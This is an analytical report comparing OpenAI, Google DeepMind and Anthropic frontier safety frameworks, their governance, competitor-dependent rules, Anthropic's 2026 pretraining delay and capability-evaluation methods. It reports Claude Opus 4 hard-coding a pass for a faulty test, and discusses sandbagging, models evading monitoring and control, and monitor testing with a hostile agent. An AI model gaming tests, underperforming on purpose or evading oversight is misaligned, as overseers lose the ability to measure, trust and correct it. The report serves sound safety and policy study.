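Most conditions on staff use of a powerful model concern misalignment. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity, since the model might otherwise get around the systems that restrict and monitor it. OpenAI can argue that the model cannot act on its own, that it reliably follows instructions, or that its permissions prevent it from causing harm. OpenAI can also rely on oversight, and test that oversight by training a deliberately hostile agent and checking whether the monitors catch it.

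At the High level for AI self-improvement, the only specific safeguard OpenAI lists is securing the model's weights against theft. This does little to restrict OpenAI's own staff, who are the most likely to use such a model to speed up AI research.

OpenAI's strongest rule applies at the Critical level in all three tracked categories. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule ends the halt once OpenAI has written the standard. A separate rule then requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In April 2025, OpenAI had not written the standard and expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It was still using the 2025 thresholds when it rated a model Critical in September 2026.

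Google DeepMind does not require an equivalent halt. It can continue training and internally using a model at a Critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation without safeguards against misuse, as long as it considers the model's security adequate. The company believes background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its staff. For Critical levels in AI research, it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before high-risk internal use, but not before further training. It periodically assesses models at the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, including their internal use, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if the risk is unacceptable.

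Anthropic's plan for automated AI research consists mostly of projects. The company will fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, assess its models' alignment, and improve its internal testing for jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the jailbreak testing goal on 6 October, almost three months early. To do so, it built an automated system and compared it with the outside testers who had tried to break its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026.

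Anthropic can use a model internally without completing these projects, and it describes its roadmap goals as public goals rather than hard commitments. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each release. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so staff may use the model for weeks before outsiders learn about the risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a related criticism from AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its policy has no binding provisions on internal use.

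The table shows the main conditions at each stage. "None specific" means the company has general rules but no condition for that level and stage.

| Level | Further training | Internal use | External release | Storage of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: biology and chemistry | None specific | None specific | Safeguards against misuse | OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, High: cybersecurity | None specific | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Safeguards against misuse | OpenAI's High standard |
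| OpenAI, High: AI self-improvement | None specific | None specific | General rule on minimizing risk | OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halt until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard, then safeguards | Safeguards, whatever the release plans | Safeguards | A Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked: weapons | Adequate security | Adequate security | Acceptable residual risk | A level Google considers adequate |
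| Google DeepMind, Critical: weapons, cyber, manipulation | Adequate security | Adequate security | Acceptable residual risk and a safety case | 2+, or another level Google considers adequate |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked: stealth | Adequate security | Acceptable residual risk, for high-risk uses | Acceptable residual risk | A level Google considers adequate |
| Google DeepMind, Critical: AI research | Adequate security | Acceptable residual risk and a safety case, for high-risk uses | Acceptable residual risk and a safety case | 3 or 4, or another level Google considers adequate |
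| Anthropic, known weapons | None specific | None specific | ASL-3 protections or better | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | None specific | None specific | At least ASL-3, for more uses | At least ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | None specific | Published account of abilities, tendencies and monitoring | The same account | None specific |
| Anthropic, automated research | Delay in two competitor scenarios | Logs and analysis of critical development work | Delay in the same two scenarios | Ambitious security research |

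### Who can approve, refuse or reverse

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. The chair makes any final decision for the group. Members serve one-year terms, which the company's leadership can renew.

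The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice, so a member who opposes a release can influence the decision but can't veto it. The board can reverse the decision, but may have to act after the chief executive has made it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means. Usually, the two executives decide first and then share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic created to help choose its board. But the board and the trust must both approve the report if a comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

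Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies across the industry have internal controls that stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff use the models. Its own plan includes logs that could reveal concerning behaviour by insiders, but no similar restriction on its chief executive.

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". The company describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, but outsiders can't tell from this whether the person who accepts a risk is also responsible for the product. The function can also exempt a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, from the full capability assessment. If a model at a Critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to inform the government, but it does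 not give the government a say in the decision.

Employees can also act as a check, because they may notice when the evidence does not support a decision. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and has a process for anonymous complaints. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member.

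### Rules that depend on competitors

All three companies can adjust their requirements in response to what other companies do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in a category if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

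When OpenAI's advisory group makes an ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the threshold. OpenAI does not attach the same conditions to this comparison, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor's model without the company announcing it.

Google DeepMind makes a similar comparison as one of several factors in its residual risk assessment. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the marginal risk of its own release, meaning the risk added to what other models already make possible, likely to be low. Unlike OpenAI, it does not require its own safeguards to remain stronger than the competitor's.

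Anthropic must explain itself more fully when it relies on marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to the total. If the whole industry's systems pose a high absolute risk, Anthropic must use the Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, and to describe both the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it thinks they add little to the total.

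Anthropic also makes two commitments to delay, which apply only to models that cross its automated research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

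These commitments do not cover the most dangerous kind of race. If Anthropic and a competitor with weak safeguards are both close to automating research, the first commitment does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because of the competitor's weak safeguards. Both commitments also require good evidence about other companies, so neither applies when that evidence is missing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but its executives would decide whether to pause. Earlier versions of its policy promised to hold back unsafe models regardless of what competitors did.

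### Collective action and the race to the bottom

Anthropic defends its approach as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. When Anthropic adopted the new approach in February 2026, it did not claim that this had already happened, but it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind similarly considers security to be of limited social value unless the entire field adopts it.

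The water-utility case shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 1 percent of attempts without AI, and in 6 percent with a competitor's unprotected model. If the first company releases an equally capable model, the rate stays at 6 percent. Its model adds five percentage points compared with a world without AI, but nothing compared with a world where the competitor's model is already available. Strong safeguards on the new model would cost money and frustrate legitimate users, while attackers would use the competitor's.

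But the same arithmetic shows a problem with relying on marginal risk. Suppose three companies have released such models. If any one of them withdrew its model, the rate would still be 6 percent, so each can correctly report that its own model adds nothing, even though together they have caused the whole increase. Under this reasoning, only the first company to release a dangerous model faces the full standard, and every later company can cite that first release to justify its own.

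A race to the bottom could begin this way even among companies that would all prefer strong safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits the decline, but the least careful company still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. Because Anthropic promises to report absolute risk, readers would at least learn that the industry as a whole is dangerous, even if no single company accepts responsibility for it.

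The collective action argument also assumes that a careful developer will lose a lot of ground by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges this assumption for competition between the United States and China. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new releases, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap might not shrink much. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead, though probably not all of it, under limits on computing power or automated research. This gives some reason to doubt that a national slowdown would be self-defeating. It is less relevant to a single American company, whose domestic competitors may be only weeks or months behind.

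Companies can also influence each other for the better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he reports, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that the effect is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

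Mowshowitz considers that concession a serious problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. Rules that depend on competitors raise a similar difficulty, because companies that copy each other's good practices can also copy the exceptions.

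The most direct solution to a collective action problem is a rule that applies to everyone. Amodei wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set the thresholds. This resembles a capability framework, except that the company would no longer define the levels or have the final say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow, and objects to leaving such decisions to the industry at all.

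### A delay that no threshold required

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had recently decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. WSOC-TV reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company will extend the delay if progress on safety is insufficient by January.

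At the same time, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and began setting up computing systems that would better protect its weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will join them. Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

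Anthropic's policy did not require the training delay. Eleven days before the announcement, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy, so a model may have crossed one of its thresholds. But even the automated research threshold requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors have strong safety measures. Amodei cited neither condition. He said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had a clear lead.

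The delay is evidence against the strongest version of the collective action argument, because Anthropic slowed one part of its work without a promise that competitors would do the same. It is unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in such a close race, yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show how investors judged the delay.

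Tech Trenches also argues that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original start date and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. However, the filing does not show how long the delay would have been without the safety concerns.

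Delaying pretraining probably postpones dangerous capabilities only slightly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic can keep improving its methods during the delay and use them when pretraining starts.

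The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, because it would apply to each new frontier model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

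These estimates measure how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, but Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment before the new model exists. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that Anthropic has not trained, so if the company fixes a serious security weakness before January, the delay could prevent a theft even though it barely changes when the capabilities arrive.

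## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

The safeguards in a capability framework take effect only after someone finds that a model has reached, or may have reached, a threshold. Evaluators can't stage a real attack to find out, so they collect indirect evidence, and the company's experts and executives judge what it implies.

### When to test

Companies start an assessment when they are about to release a model, when a model has become much more capable, or when enough time has passed since the last one. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions, it first checks general benchmark scores and other basic information. It repeats the full assessment only if a version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks.

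OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release. It also assesses agents for internal use if they can do substantially more than earlier systems. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it also tests an unfinished version. A change in access can require a new assessment even when the model stays the same. For example, customers who can train a model further on their own data may be able to undo its refusals, so the earlier findings might no longer apply.

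When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy was to first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if it had four times the effective compute of the earlier one, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as computing power, so a model has four times as much if it performs as well as the earlier one would have with four times the computing power. Anthropic aimed to finish the full assessment and make its decision within about a month.

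Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed.

### Choosing tasks that stand in for the threat

Evaluators divide the route to an attack into stages and test a model on the ones that stop most people. Testing a model on a replica network, as in the hypothetical water-utility case, is one way to do this. For biological weapons, OpenAI writes questions on five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent.

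Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that they cover knowledge an attacker would need but that is not enough to cause harm. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Longer written questions let specialists judge whether an answer is complete and practical. In agentic tasks, the model works through many steps by itself with software tools. In red-teaming, experts may spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model. The most direct test is a human uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't.

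Anthropic used all of these methods on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and described the results in their system card, a report that a company publishes with a new model. Its finding about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rested mostly on evidence about biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. A US nuclear agency tested the models for nuclear and radiological risks but gave Anthropic only high-level results.

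OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, because it releases models too often to repeat slower studies each time. Its Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. These studies are much closer to the real threat than automated tests are, but few companies had done the most direct kind, human uplift trials, by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial at only one of seven companies, Anthropic. By November, Google DeepMind was also using the results of an outside uplift trial.

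### Bringing out a model's full ability

An attacker may have months to find the best way to use a model, while evaluators often have only weeks. Evaluators make up for this by using a version of the model that rarely refuses, choosing its most powerful settings, and connecting it to the best tools available. OpenAI also considers how much access attackers will have. If it plans to publish a model's weights, for instance, its evaluators should train the model further, because attackers could do the same.

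For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic provided search and biology tools and let the models reason at length in most tests. Its staff studied the failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. In 2023, Anthropic had set a more specific standard, under which it counted any ability that a model could gain through extra work for less than 1 percent of the cost of its original training. It dropped that figure in October 2024 and now tries to match the effort it expects from attackers.

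Evaluators also have to decide how many attempts the model gets. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the system card for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer, counts a cybersecurity challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. This is appropriate for hacking because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again, but less so for laboratory advice, because a novice may not be able to tell one good answer from eleven bad ones.

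OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models.

### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose, as an illustration, that the water company's evaluators give a model 60 independent tasks and it fails all of them. The model's true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The evaluators can look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

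(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 4.9 percent, because if the true rate were higher, the model would fail all 60 tasks less than one time in twenty. To lower the bound to 1 percent, the evaluators would need about 300 tasks without a success.

A 4.9 percent success rate may still be dangerous, because an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

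The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble the real attack. Ten attempts at each of six tasks provide much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 60, because a model that lacks one necessary skill may fail the same task every time. OpenAI acknowledges a related weakness in its confidence intervals, which mostly reflect variation between attempts at the same problem, not between problems. OpenAI calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing samples from the attempts it observed. If every attempt failed, every sample will contain only failures, and the interval will run from zero to zero even if the true success rate is higher.

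### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

The safety buffer between an alert threshold and a capability threshold has to cover the progress models make before the next assessment. Its size therefore depends on how fast models are improving and how long the company will wait before testing again.

As an illustration, suppose that the water company measures how many steps of an attack a model can complete in a row. The number doubles every four months, and the next assessment is six months away. By then the number will have grown by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.83, so the alert threshold must sit at 1 ÷ 2.83, or about 35 percent of the capability threshold. In general:

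alert threshold ÷ capability threshold = 2^(−months until the next assessment ÷ months per doubling)

Suppose the number of steps that models can complete doubles every four months, and the company waits six months between tests. If the capability threshold is 20 steps, the company should respond when a model completes seven, which puts the alert threshold at about 35 percent of the capability threshold. If the evaluators need another month to analyse the next results, the alert threshold falls to about 30 percent. If the number of steps doubles every three months instead, a six-month wait requires an alert threshold of 25 percent.

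The formula works only for an ability that evaluators can measure in units. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, is one of the few candidates. Most thresholds are described only in words. In practice, Google can base its alert thresholds on test results, expert assessments and other information. It may test more often or change the alert threshold if models improve faster than it expected.

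In its first policy, Anthropic tried to set the buffer in effective compute. It tested for warning signs after every fourfold increase and every three months, and it aimed to design tests that a model would start to pass at one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below that point at one test could have four times the effective compute by the next. It would then be at two-thirds of the dangerous level, and training could continue for another 1.5-fold increase while evaluators finished their work.

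In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much scores would improve before the next round of tests. The science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. Effective compute measures general progress in training, and nobody knew how much of it separated a particular test score from the ability to help make a weapon. Anthropic also extended the three-month interval to six months because it found that its teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than the usual fourfold increase in training.

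Anthropic was probably right that little evidence supported the number six. But uncertainty about the speed of progress is also a reason for a larger buffer. Outsiders can't check an informal forecast the way they could have checked whether Anthropic tested at the promised intervals.

### Three possible findings

After the tests, the evaluators write a report and someone judges whether the model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group considers how reliable an automated test was as well as the model's score, so a high score alone is not enough to conclude that the model has reached the threshold. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more research.

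To place a model below a threshold under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most serious threats, provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that realistic attackers could not bring those skills out. It also had to forecast how the results might change before the next assessment.

Evaluators may show that a model is below the threshold, show that it has reached it, or be unable to rule out that it has. Anthropic notes that showing that a model has reached a threshold is much harder and usually requires human trials. A company that waited for such proof could leave a dangerous model in public use for months before acting.

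For this reason, Anthropic's 2025 policy treated a model as having passed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. Google DeepMind similarly labels a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level) and adds safeguards accordingly. OpenAI's framework leaves the matter to the advisory group's judgement.

The main argument for requiring safeguards when test results are inconclusive is that missing safeguards could contribute to thousands of deaths, while unnecessary ones cost money and sometimes block legitimate biologists. The rule also gives companies a reason to test thoroughly, since they could otherwise avoid expensive safeguards by running weak tests.

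But under this rule, evaluators reach the same finding for a model that barely worries them and one that is almost certainly dangerous, so the finding becomes less informative as more models receive it. In 2026, Anthropic began to put less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on the overall level of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

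### Claude Opus 4: a result close to the line

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Like Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons, the relevant threshold concerned help for people with basic technical training, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the weaker ASL-2 protections. The table compares the two models' main results.

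| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
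| LAB-Bench, a test of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three | Close to human level |

In the uplift trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. All the participants made critical errors.

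The uplift from Opus 4 was below the 2.8× limit, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The trial's small size supports that decision. Anthropic reported the averages for the internet and Opus 4 groups with a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the true averages were at opposite ends of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3× or as high as 6.3×, a range that includes both acceptable and clearly dangerous results. The trial also could not have shown an uplift of 5×, the upper limit, because the internet group scored 25 percent and even perfect plans from the Opus 4 group would have been an uplift of only 4×.

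The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, though it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one virology task and between the two thresholds on the other. It scored slightly worse than earlier Claude models on the weapons questions, but Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

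Sonnet 4 also scored between the two thresholds on both virology tasks, but Anthropic ruled out that it had reached the capability threshold. This is defensible because its uplift was much lower and the specialists saw little added danger. Still, a stricter company could have concluded from the same results that it could not rule this out for either model.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. By adopting them early, Anthropic could test and improve them before they became necessary, and it might remove them if later tests placed the model below the threshold. The company's report on the decision cites the model's clear improvement over its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan says that under such uncertainty "we want to bias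 towards caution". Anthropic did rule out that the model had reached the next threshold, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes.

### ChatGPT agent: many small steps

In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical weapons. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it argued that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

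ChatGPT agent improved little on earlier models in the automated tests. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it did no better than they did. It scored highest among the models on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, it beat about 80 percent of the experts but scored below their combined answers.

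People who used the model found more reason for concern. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the model ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could condense days of research into minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. But it gave wrong details that could set a somewhat experienced person back by months.

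None of these results shows that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's argument about small steps is still good, for the same reason that a fixed baseline is useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports the same precautionary rating for a later model, again without definitive evidence.

The rating changed why OpenAI considered its model safe. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* observes that OpenAI had previously relied on its models' lack of dangerous abilities, and now relied on its safeguards for the first time. Errors in testing the safeguards therefore mattered more.

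### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: an alert that the company later cleared

On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Deep Think gave more detailed answers than earlier models and could help with some stages of some attacks. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the Critical level. In the meantime, it added safeguards, including monitoring and limits on abusive accounts, and wrote an internal safety case for them.

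By November, Google DeepMind had concluded that Deep Think was below the Critical level and that its newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not even reached the alert threshold, although Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a benchmark about cloning DNA. The company had changed its standard between the two assessments. The old Critical level required a substantial increase in a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties, while the new one requires additional expected harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind considers the new standard better matched to real-world harm. It had kept the details of its earlier threat models secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the models rather than the change in standard. It kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

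Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for cybersecurity, and the alert remained in place. Deep Think then solved 4 of 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12. Google DeepMind had by then added 13 harder challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. The company concluded that the model was below the Critical level. Thirteen failures are weak evidence by themselves. If they were independent trials, the calculation used for the 60 tasks would give an upper bound of about 21 percent on the model's success rate. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the next version also reached the alert threshold but not the Critical level.

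### How tests mislead

The easiest problem to notice is a saturated benchmark, one on which models already score too high for it to be informative. Anthropic set its threshold for one virology test at the average expert score of 22.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded that score, and Anthropic did not think that model needed stronger protections, so a pass by Opus 4 was little evidence that it needed them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the same pattern in most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, with models mostly below expert level in early 2023 and soon clearly above it.

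A saturated test can cause a false alarm, but it can also lead evaluators to miss a real danger. If they replace each test that models pass with a harder one, they may keep concluding that the danger is still distant. Anthropic had this concern about a set of questions on unusual biological engineering. Gradual improvements could hide the point at which a model became dangerous, so the company did not treat the results as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below its next threshold.

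Scores can also be too high because a model has seen the questions during training or can find the answers online. Evaluators can detect this by using unpublished questions or turning off web access and checking whether the score drops. OpenAI initially reported a score of 43 percent for o3 on its questions about faulty laboratory procedures, just above the median expert's 42 percent. After OpenAI corrected further for answers found online, o3 scored below the median expert.

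Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes a dangerous model look safe. Evaluators can spot it when a small change in the test changes the score a lot. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the system apparently changed and began to answer after a single short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches and calculations. It then scored below o3 on some questions. Anthropic ran LAB-Bench without the search and biology tools that an attacker would have. On one of its virology tasks, the version of the model without safeguards did worse than the finished product, even though evaluators use such versions to measure a model's full ability.

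A model might also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. For example, in an ordinary programming task, Claude Opus 4 faced a test that seemed to contain a mistake. It wrote code that detected when that test was running and returned the answer needed to pass, which made the code look better than it was. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that recognises the test could instead make itself look less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. To detect this, evaluators can check whether a model does much worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless tasks that need the same skills, or whether its score jumps after a little further training.

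If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans to either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's real score. Google DeepMind tests directly for the abilities a model would need to deceive its evaluators. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on understanding its own situation and 1 of 4 on stealth. These low scores are only somewhat reassuring, since a model could fail such challenges on purpose.

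Finally, a test can leave out obstacles that would stop a real attacker. Anthropic's uplift trial graded written plans, and participants didn't have to grow a virus or obtain restricted materials. Experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and Anthropic is unsure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world. A model can therefore help people write very good plans but be of little use in a laboratory. Evaluators can find out whether this is the case only by comparing written results with physical work.

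Such comparisons are slow. Google DeepMind based its decision on Gemini 3 Pro partly on early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. The trial's Gemini model was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

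## Setting a threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for automated AI research concerns how soon models will reach all the other thresholds, whereas weapons thresholds concern harms that a model could help someone cause. If models start to improve twice as fast, a safety buffer meant to last six months lasts three, and a company has half as long to build its next safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives this as a reason to test models on AI research before other fields, because faster progress in AI research could make every other threat "develop very quickly".

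Companies worry most about a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a model speeds up the research that produces its successor, which then speeds up the research further. Each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build the next one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic also warned investors that some of its processes may become hard for any group of humans to understand and control, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

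The threshold for automated AI research is unusually hard to define because it depends on how a whole company's research changes over months, which a trial with forty volunteers cannot measure.

### How the companies word it

The table compares the levels in OpenAI's 2025 framework, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and Anthropic's current policy.

| Level | What has to happen | Baseline |
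|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Full automation of AI research: either an agent surpasses human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes one-fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google, acceleration | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has accelerated substantially | Historical rates |
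| Google, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | About the same total cost |
| Anthropic, replacement | Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers | Up to five times the cost |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI capabilities improve at twice the rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Both the rate expected without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate seen without it |

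OpenAI defines its High level by how much a model helps individual researchers, so a model can reach it before the company's overall progress speeds up much, which makes the level a useful early warning. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the level is low enough that models below it aren't frightening in this category.

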